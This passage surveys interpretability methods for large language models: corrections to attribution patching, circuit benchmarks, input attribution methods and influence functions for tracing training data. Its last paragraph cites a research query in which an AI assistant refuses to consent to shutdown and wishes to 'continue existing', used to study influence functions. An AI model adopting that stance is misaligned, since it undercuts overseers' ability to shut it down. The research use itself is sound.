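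Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The tasks are to complete the sentences about Mary and John, the sentences about the years of a war, and statements of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
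| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The headline claim that the correction cuts error by up to 82% comes from the first row. On facts, the correction removes less than a tenth of the error in either large model, and on Pythia a single correction more than doubles the error. The failure on facts is hard to explain by curvature alone. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the move, should approach the exact effect as the points get closer together, but ten points still left an error of 41% on facts in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Either ten points are too few for such large changes, or something else is wrong with the estimates.

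Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task. That figure is correct for their setup but a little misleading, because for heads the approximation takes more computation than the exact measurement. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang needed those exact effects anyway to calculate the errors.

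Their own correction saves time only if one calculation covers many components. An appendix describes such a calculation, which moves all components together and measures each one's share. Each share includes interactions with the other components, which patching one component at a time leaves out. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to a batched form of integrated gradients.

Their comparison with AtP* also deserves caution, because no official code for AtP* existed and they wrote their own version. On Pythia-410M's attention heads, they report a 2.9% error for AtP* and 1.0% for their correction. They describe AtP*'s GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list AtP* as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching. But Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop drops each layer in turn and needs many backward passes. The comparison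 may therefore be weak evidence about the original method, and the claim that earlier repairs consider only local curvature doesn't fit GradDrop well.

The correction can still rescue an important component. In GPT-2 small, the twelfth head of the fifth layer has the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John sentences. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th, outside a 26-head shortlist. The corrected estimate was 0.40, which moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a head that detects repeated names, but the original circuit study classified it as one that attends to the preceding token.)

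They also propose a warning score, which is the size of the curvature term that the original estimate omits, divided by the size of that estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the estimates it flagged were not off by that much. Calculating the score requires the same Hessian product as a single correction, so flagging components first saves work mainly when the fix uses several steps.

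### Measuring a few components to correct the rest

Another way to reduce the error is to measure it directly on a sample. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt the errors of most neurons lean the same way. Their method, Guided-AP, works on one layer at a time:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
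2. Sort the neurons by estimated size into eight equal groups and patch a few from each.
3. Take the median of the errors in this sample and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median is a better correction than the mean because a few neurons have much larger errors than the rest. If five sampled errors are 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.300, the median is 0.011 and the mean is 0.068. Adding the mean would make most of the estimates less accurate.

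With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% for the Mary-and-John sentences, 20% for subject–verb agreement and 26% for facts. These reductions are relative to a method that uses the same running time to patch the components with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. The improvement over raw attribution patching would be larger. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the reductions were between 14% and 18%. Zhang and colleagues tested three layers in each model, and used only ten prompts for one of the tasks on the largest model.

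These percentages concern the average over all neurons in a layer, most of which hardly matter. On Gemma, both methods identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction mainly improved estimates of the many small effects that a circuit search would discard. Rounding may also explain some of the error the two methods share. When the researchers rescored the Gemma results with a more precise calculation of the output, the advantage fell to between 10% and 23%.

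Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On the Mary-and-John sentences, patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the error on Gemma below 1% of the total effect. On subject–verb agreement, patching just 32 neurons met that target in a third of Guided-AP's time. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the estimate of its average effect on new ones. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error of the averages on factual prompts by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected attribution patching. On the Mary-and-John sentences, it raised the error of one model's averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the measured prompts were unrepresentative because they chose to measure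 heads where the estimates were large. Even where the correction works, they project that it saves computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### What other groups found

Zhang and Wang co-wrote both papers, so results from other researchers are especially valuable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the low-compute procedure but replaced the gradient. Its method, relevance patching, passes credit backwards through the network using coefficients designed for each kind of operation. At an activation function, for instance, it can use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, which may be close to zero even where the output is large.

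*RelP* compared relevance patching and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompts, in eight models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching came closer to the exact effects, particularly for the outputs of whole feed-forward layers and for the running sum. Kramár and colleagues had warned that attribution patching might do badly on such large units, since curvature can cause more error when the change is larger. Exact patching of whole layers takes little compute anyway, unless the researcher also wants to separate the tokens of a long prompt. Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, is an author of both AtP* and *RelP*, so the work on relevance patching isn't entirely independent of the earlier work.

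A shared benchmark makes it harder for each group to choose the test that suits its method. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of finding circuits on the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It fixes the contrast prompts and keeps some test data private.

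It scores a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from the contrast prompt:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the output score of the original answer minus that of the contrast answer, and the "empty" circuit is the model with every component replaced. If *m* is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the proposed one, then *f* = 5.4/6 = 0.9. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that lower *m*. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. A higher *f* improves the first measure, while any distance from 1 worsens the second.

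In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the network did best at finding circuits. This supports using gradient estimates to find circuits, because the benchmark tests each circuit as a whole rather than the accuracy of each estimate. Mueller and colleagues chose the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the multiple-choice questions because researchers had not. However, the largest model in the benchmark is small by current standards.

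Later work with the benchmark gives relevance patching some further support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in two of the benchmark's best attribution methods with relevance patching's coefficients, and found that these worked well for connections between large modules, including in Llama 3.1. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its attributions instead of computing them from a formula, feed-forward layers accounted for most of the disagreement between the methods' rankings. Two methods may therefore agree closely on attention heads but much less on the rest of the network.

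Better derivatives are one way to find better circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark also did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Importance scores can change with the method or the prompts even when each calculation is correct, and both techniques address this problem.

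### Accurate scores, wrong circuit

Backup components, which can mislead ACDC, also cause problems for rankings. If either of two heads is enough to supply the right name, the exact effect of replacing just one of them is zero, so a circuit built from the top of even a perfectly accurate ranking contains neither. Replacing everything outside the circuit then removes both heads at once, and the model fails.

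Zhang and Wang's own results include a milder case. On the Mary-and-John sentences in Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction reduced the error on the top heads from 16.5% to 6.6%. But when they used the benchmark to score circuits of connections for the same model and task, the distance from the full model's behaviour rose from 0.045 with plain attribution patching to 0.054 with the correction. In the other five combinations of model and task they tested, the correction did better on both measures. More accurate scores therefore usually lead to a better circuit, but a researcher still has to test the circuit.

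Testing components in pairs would reveal the two interchangeable heads. Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form 13.1 million pairs, which would take about three weeks to test per prompt pair on the hardware assumed above. Its neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt form more than 10¹⁸ pairs. If a third head were interchangeable with the other two, testing pairs would miss them.

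## How well can a large model's answer be attributed to parts of its input?

Input attribution starts with far fewer parts to test than activation patching, because a prompt of 20 sentences can be split into 20 parts however many neurons the model has. As with activation patching, the difficulty is testing combinations, since 20 sentences have more than a million subsets. Methods differ mainly in which subsets they test and how they combine the results.

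### Four ways to divide the credit

Erasure, the simplest method, deletes one part of the input at a time. If *v* is the score, such as the probability of the answer, then

erasure score of part *i* = *v*(all parts) − *v*(all parts except *i*)

Removing each of an input's *n* parts in turn and measuring how the model's answer changes takes *n* + 1 forward passes. The results can mislead when parts depend on one another, as the words "not bad" do when a model judges whether a film review is positive.

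| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 |

One way to score a word's contribution is to delete it and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls, but these scores can mislead when words interact. Suppose a model gives a review containing the phrase "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.3. The scores add up to 0.9, although deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.2, to 0.5. The score for "bad" also suggests that the word favours a positive verdict, although adding "bad" alone lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. If a review contained two interchangeable words, such as "superb" and "wonderful", each would score zero because the other would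 still support the same verdict. Interchangeable attention heads can score zero in activation patching for the same reason.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a remedy in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The Shapley value of a part is its average effect over every order in which the parts could be added:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

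The sum runs over all subsets *S* that leave out part *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in the subset. Two words can be added in two orders. The word "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it is added first and by +0.6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.3, which average −0.05. The two values now add up to 0.2, the total change from adding both words. But someone who sees only −0.05 will conclude that "bad" hardly matters, when it lowers the probability a lot in one order and raises it a lot in the other.

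Computing exact Shapley values for n input segments requires scoring every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. At one run per second, 20 segments take 12 days (1,048,576 runs) and 30 segments take 34 years. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of subsets or orderings, which introduces some error.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also samples. It deletes random subsets of the input, runs the model on what remains, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula is a local surrogate, a stand-in for the model that needs to be accurate only near one input. LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

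Σ *π*(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − (*w*₀ + Σ *wᵢzᵢ*)]²

Here *z* lists which parts remain, with *zᵢ* equal to 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if not. *f*(*z*) is the model's score for that version, and *π*(*z*) makes versions closer to the original count more. The weight *wᵢ* is the attribution for part *i*. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero weights small.

If LIME counts the four versions of the review equally and applies no penalty, it also gives 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, note that certain weighted regressions compute exactly the Shapley values. The scores do not show that LIME's formula misses every probability in the table by 0.175. It misses because a sum of separate weights cannot represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

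Gradient methods delete nothing. Let *xᵢ* be the vector for token *i*, *q* the probability of the answer, and ∇*ᵢq* the gradient of that probability with respect to the vector. Three common scores are

gradient norm = ‖∇*ᵢq*‖₁

input × gradient = ∇*ᵢq* · *xᵢ*

integrated gradients = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∇*ᵢq*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) d*α*

The gradient norm adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's entries. Gradient-times-input resembles attribution patching but scores tokens instead of components. Both can be near zero for a decisive word if the probability has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′*, often all zeros, to the actual input *x*. Its scores add up to the difference in probability between *x* and *x′*.

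| Method | Runs needed for 20 parts |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input × gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients with 20 steps | 20 forward and 20 backward passes |
| Erasure | 21 forward passes |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 forward passes |

A larger model makes each run more expensive but does not change the number of runs.

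### Long prompts and long answers

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers that read a short input and return one label. A language model may read a hundred pages and reply with several paragraphs, so anyone applying these methods has to decide how to divide the input into parts and which score to use for the reply.

Erasing the tokens in a 10,000-token document one at a time takes 10,001 model runs, while erasing its sentences takes 401 if there are 400 of them. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, also prefer sentences because a single token often means little without its neighbours. However, sentence-level scores give less detail. If "not bad" falls inside one sentence, the two words share one score, which doesn't show how they interact.

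A response is a sequence of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far:

log *P*(response | prompt) = Σ log *P*(token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens of the response)

One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer yields all of these terms, so the model does not have to generate any new text. A user can examine one sentence of the answer by adding up only that sentence's terms. The user can also subtract the probability of a chosen alternative, as in the comparison of "Mary" with "John".

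Commercial models restrict the choice of attribution method further. Researchers cannot compute gradients without the weights, and some services return only text, not probabilities. A researcher using such a service has to rerun the model after each deletion from the input and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. The model's wording may also vary between runs when nothing is deleted, which adds noise to every comparison.

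### A test with one decisive example

An attribution is hard to check when nobody knows which part of the prompt the model relied on. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) built puzzles in which a single example settles the answer. In one, the prompt shows that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. Only one example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to work out that "i" becomes "iii".

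Five tasks had this form. In a sixth, the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. For each task, Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions and tested six models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They first trained the models on similar puzzles, so that nearly all answers were correct, and left out the wrong ones. Versions without this extra training showed much the same pattern. An attribution method succeeded if it gave the decisive example the highest score or, on a more lenient measure, one of the two highest. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would succeed 10% of the time on the first measure and 20% on the second.

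Erasure did best overall. Among the gradient methods, the simplest, the gradient norm, usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients did badly because it follows a straight path from zeros to the input. The midpoint of that path may still mean something like "good" when the input is the vector for "excellent", but it may not represent any task when the input is a list of examples.

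Gemma-2-2B is a large exception to the success of erasure. When the researchers removed the decisive example, the model evidently fell back on a default rule. On one task it still answered 98% of questions correctly when the first rule was the right one, but only 0.5% when the second was. On another task the figures were 100% and 0%. When the default happens to be right, deleting the decisive example changes nothing. Ye and colleagues list erasure as failing for this model on four of the five ambiguous tasks. It did not fail on the puzzle about adding or doubling, where the default was weaker (34.5% and 65.5%).

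The low score they count as a limitation of erasure is partly due to a limitation of the test. Erasure measures how much the model's answer changes when an example is removed, so a low score is correct if the model would have given the same answer without it. Which example *ought* to have settled the matter is a separate question.

Gradient-based attributions tended to get worse as the size of Gemma 2 increased from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Asking the model which example had helped most worked better in the larger versions, but much less well when the prompt contained more examples. The gradient-based methods held steady or improved with more examples.

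Some evidence suggests that attribution gets harder as models grow, but it is limited. It comes mainly from three sizes of one model family and from artificial puzzles, and all six models tested date from 2023 or 2024. Ye and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models of 70 billion parameters or more. Newer studies, including those below, compare methods on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters or on commercial models of undisclosed size, and do not measure how attribution changes across a wide range of sizes.

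### When the answer depends on the model's own text

Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ye and colleagues tested this case with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B on the puzzle about adding or doubling, and computed attributions only for the final answer.

| Method | Decisive example first | Decisive example in top two | Share of total score on the model's own reasoning |
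|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input × gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | |

Erasure was the best method overall without written reasoning, but it fell to about chance when the model wrote out its reasoning. The last column suggests that this is because, once the model has written down the rule, its final answer depends mostly on that sentence. Deleting the example that led to the rule then makes little difference.

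*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method for tracing indirect influence. CAGE attributes each generated sentence to everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B. The model writes an intermediate step that draws 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and then an answer that draws 0.7 on the step and 0.3 on B. Looking only at direct influence from the prompt would credit B with everything. CAGE passes the step's share back to its sources:

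influence of A = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

influence of B = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

For longer responses, the same calculation is *Y* = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where the matrix *A* holds the direct influences, *I* is the identity matrix and *Y* holds the total influences. Walker and Ewetz call *A* an attribution graph. Their graph contains only pieces of text, although other researchers use the same name for graphs of features inside a network.

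CAGE was tested on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured the share of relevant sentences that received credit within 50% of an even split. Across four models and five underlying attribution methods, CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average. The gains were large for methods that alter the input. For example, with simple sentence replacement on Qwen 3 4B, the share rose from 0.19 to 0.44. Results with integrated gradients were mixed, and on Llama 3 8B the share fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

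This measure rewards explanations that spread credit as a person would, but the model may not have used the sentences evenly. A second test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, deletes prompt sentences in order of their scores and checks how quickly the original response becomes improbable. CAGE did better in every comparison, but its gains were smaller than on the first test, averaging 11% on two datasets and 16% on the word problems. The paper's abstract describes average gains of up to 40% as gains in faithfulness, although the 40% figure comes from the first test.

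CAGE also simplifies by treating each step as a mixture of its sources, with influence passed along in fixed proportions. It sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sentence that made the output less likely, so an instruction to leave something out may receive no credit for suppressing part of the answer. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative influences carry information, but found that keeping them made the totals unstable.

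### Explaining a model that only answers queries

Deletion-based methods need no access to a model's weights, so researchers can run them on commercial models. Dehghani's (2025) master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, applied a relative of LIME to GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. This method repeatedly alters the prompt, only 30 times in some tests, and measures how far the distribution of outputs shifts. It can be applied to models of any size, though the number of queries it needs can be an obstacle.

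Rezaee and colleagues limited LIME to 1,000 queries per prompt, or to 2ᴺ, the number of subsets of the prompt's *N* sentences, if that was lower. The 1,000-query cap takes effect at 10 sentences, which have 1,024 subsets. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, and a prompt of that length has 32,768 subsets, so LIME's 1,000 queries covered only about 3% of them.

To avoid querying the model they wanted to explain for every new prompt, Rezaee and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 of its outputs. One part of the network learns which prompt sentences and response sentences go together, and a second part learns to pick out the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen part of the response. The network has 181 million parameters in total. It needs no further queries after training, so after 20 prompts it has used fewer queries overall than LIME.

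They then compared the chosen sentences with those from other methods on a task where the model writes a biography from a list of facts. The model wrote the text again, once with only the chosen sentences and once without them. The gap is how much better the first version preserved the sentence under study, so larger gaps are better. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Gap in logical entailment | Gap in text similarity | Gap in likelihood |
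|---|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME with text-only access | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar strings | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

For the entailment column, a separate model judges whether the new text implies the original sentence. For the likelihood column, the researchers scored the original sentence directly under each shortened prompt. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main measure because the other two reward shared wording. That choice is reasonable for a biography that copies its facts, and the surrogate comes close to LIME on entailment. On the other two measures it does far worse, even worse than a program that looks for similar strings. They also state that the surrogate beats models' self-explanations on entailment, but in their results Gemma-2-9B scores 0.289 when it explains its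 own output and the surrogate scores 0.228.

Besides losing accuracy, the surrogate has to learn each target model separately, and the versions tested so far work only on the kind of task they learned. It scores a new answer by predicting from past pairings of prompts and responses, without deleting anything and querying the target model again. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, not causal. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the answer, the surrogate gave 82% of the credit to that added request, while GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to score the same sentences, gave it 0% and 20%. No correct score exists to compare these with, and only further queries could show which was closest.

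### Keeping the interactions

An alternative to averaging interactions away is to report them. The probability for "not bad" can be written as a starting value, a term for each word, and a term for the pair:

0.7 = 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.7

The last term, the interaction, shows that each word lowers the score alone but the two together raise it strongly. This pattern is not visible in the Shapley values, which split the interaction evenly and add 0.35 to each word.

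An input with 20 segments has 1,048,576 such terms, one for each subset. Kang, Butler and colleagues observed in *SPEX* (2025) that most of these terms are usually close to zero. Their method uses a related expansion, a Fourier transform for yes-or-no variables. It uses a scheme from error-correcting codes to choose which segments to delete, so that each large term leaves a pattern in the model's scores that a decoder can recognise. They report that the method handles about 1,000 segments, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of finding interactions. They also report that it reconstructs the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each segment one score. They applied it to GPT-4o Mini as well, whose weights are not public.

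SPEX still takes tens of thousands of runs to explain one answer, which is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on a second regularity, that a group of segments with a strong joint effect usually contains smaller groups that also have effects. In "not bad", for instance, each word also has an effect on its own. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's scores on shortened prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

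Both methods depend on these regularities. If an answer depends only on whether two statements in a contract agree, each statement may have no effect on its own, and a procedure that builds large interactions from small ones could miss the pair. A judgement about a novel's tone might depend on hundreds of sentences that each contribute a little in combination, in which case there may be no short list of terms to find.

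### What a deletion means

With unlimited computing power, one could calculate exact Shapley values for any prompt, but the values would still depend on how one defines the absence of a word.

Deleting a word often leaves text that no one would write, so the model's output may change because the sentence is broken and not because information is missing. Ye and colleagues blocked attention to the erased token in every layer, which keeps the other tokens at their original positions but puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Some methods that Walker and Ewetz tested replace a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, and one uses another language model to generate a natural substitute.

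Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the possible substitutes. For token *i* in a prompt *p* with response *r*, their score is

*Aᵢ* = log [*P*(*r* | *p*) / *P*(*r* | *p* with token *i* unknown)]

The denominator sums over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The full sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary and requires the model's probabilities, so text-only access is not enough.

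Averaging over likely replacements gives more natural text, but it also changes what the score measures. Suppose a prompt asks about the weather in "New York" and the context makes "York" 95% likely after "New". Even if every other word made the response impossible, the score for "York" would be only log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Changing "York" to "Orleans" would alter the answer completely, yet "York" gets almost no credit because it is predictable from the context. Replacing it with random words would give it a high score, but mostly because of nonsense such as "New table". Sarpong and Commey show that the two approaches agree in general only when the parts of an input are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

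Attribution methods disagree partly because they make different choices of this kind. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is also a limit on what anyone can infer from the scores. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If the possible models are varied enough, as even modest neural networks are, someone who knows only the scores may do no better than random guessing on questions such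 as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two possible models:

*f*(*x*) = *x*  and  *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*²

Both functions go from 0 to 1, so a complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in each case. But at *x* = 1 the first function has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1, so the score doesn't show whether increasing the input slightly would raise or lower the output.

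Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved something narrower. The theorem doesn't cover plain erasure, which isn't complete, as the total of 0.9 for "not bad" showed, though erasure has other problems. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the scores won't mislead, for small networks as well as large ones, but it doesn't show that they mislead for every model.

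Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing it directly by running the model. If the question is whether a loan assessment would change if the applicant were 60 instead of 40, two prompts that differ only in age will answer it for that application. Repeating the comparison over a few hundred applications would show how often age matters, with fewer queries than a single LIME explanation that uses 1,000.

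## Can a large model's answer be traced to its training data?

The direct way to measure how much one training story contributed to the answer "Mary" is to retrain the model without that story and compare the scores. For a large model, this would take far too much computing power.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through 365 million web passages, or 160 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 178 days on the hardware assumed earlier. Retraining once without each passage would take 178 million years. Each comparison would also need many runs, because training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents. These choices make two models trained on identical data differ somewhat,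 and the difference is probably larger than any that one story could cause.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would respond if one example counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang brought the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The loss *L*(*z*) measures how badly the model predicts an example *z*, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving *z* a little extra weight *ε* adds *ε*∇*L*(*z*) to that gradient, and the parameters have to move by some amount *Δ* to cancel it. If *H* is the Hessian of the average loss, now taken over the model's parameters, then

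*HΔ* = −*ε*∇*L*(*z*), so *Δ* = −*εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Multiplying by the gradient of a score *f*, such as the log-probability of "Mary", gives the effect on the answer per unit of weight:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The training gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the test gradient ∇*f* describes which parameter changes would affect the answer. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a parameter change, which is small in directions where the loss on the other examples rises steeply. Setting *ε* to −1/*N* gives an estimate of the effect of removing one of *N* examples.

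Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts that parameter's value for every example. The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the trained parameter is the mean, 3, and *H* is 1. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the parameter by −0.75. Retraining without it changes the parameter by −1, from 3 to 2. With a million examples, the two figures would agree almost exactly.

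Neural networks break the formula's assumptions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and *H* may have no inverse. Researchers therefore tend to use a simplified Hessian that cannot have negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result does not estimate the effect of retraining. It estimates how the finished model would respond to extra weight on the example if its parameters and outputs had to stay close to their present values. An example that changed the course of early training might therefore have a large effect on a retrained model but a very small estimated influence.

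For a model with 70 billion parameters, *H* has about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, which would fill roughly 10 billion terabytes at two bytes each. Iterative methods can multiply *H*⁻¹ by a vector without storing *H*, but they often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and they must be rerun for every answer. The formula also requires a gradient for every training example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing these gradients for a whole corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining, the main phase of training on general text.

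### Simplifying the curvature

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does without the Hessian. A step of plain gradient descent on example *z*, with learning rate *η*, changes the loss on a test example by about

−*η* ∇*L*(test) · ∇*L*(*z*)

Adding this up over every step that used *z* gives its total contribution. The sum assumes that each step uses one example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic because it would make training far too slow. The sum also leaves out how later steps strengthen or undo what the model learned from *z*. In practice, TracIn reduces computation further by calculating gradients only at a few saved checkpoints and for selected layers.

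Low-rank methods keep only the Hessian's directions of strongest curvature. According to Grosse and colleagues, researchers had scaled this approach to vision models with 300 million parameters by 2022. It discards whatever the model learned in the other directions, and it can also require a lot of computation. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters, the low-rank approach gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC, the block-structured method.

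EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so *H* splits into one block per weight matrix. A matrix in Chinchilla's feed-forward layers, with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, has 268 million weights, and its block would still have 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. EK-FAC approximates the block using two tables with a total of 1.1 billion entries. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at the outputs vary together. The approximation would be exact if the inputs and gradients were independent. They aren't, so EK-FAC partly corrects the error by measuring the curvature again along each direction that the two tables define.

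### What Grosse and colleagues found at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, computing influence only for the feed-forward weights. They searched for influential 512-token sequences in two ways. The first method examined only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is quick but misses any influence between texts with different wording. The second scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and shared the computation across many queries. This scan covered about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the training data.

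In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to shutdown and says it would like to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the top 20 training sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Other queries showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes.

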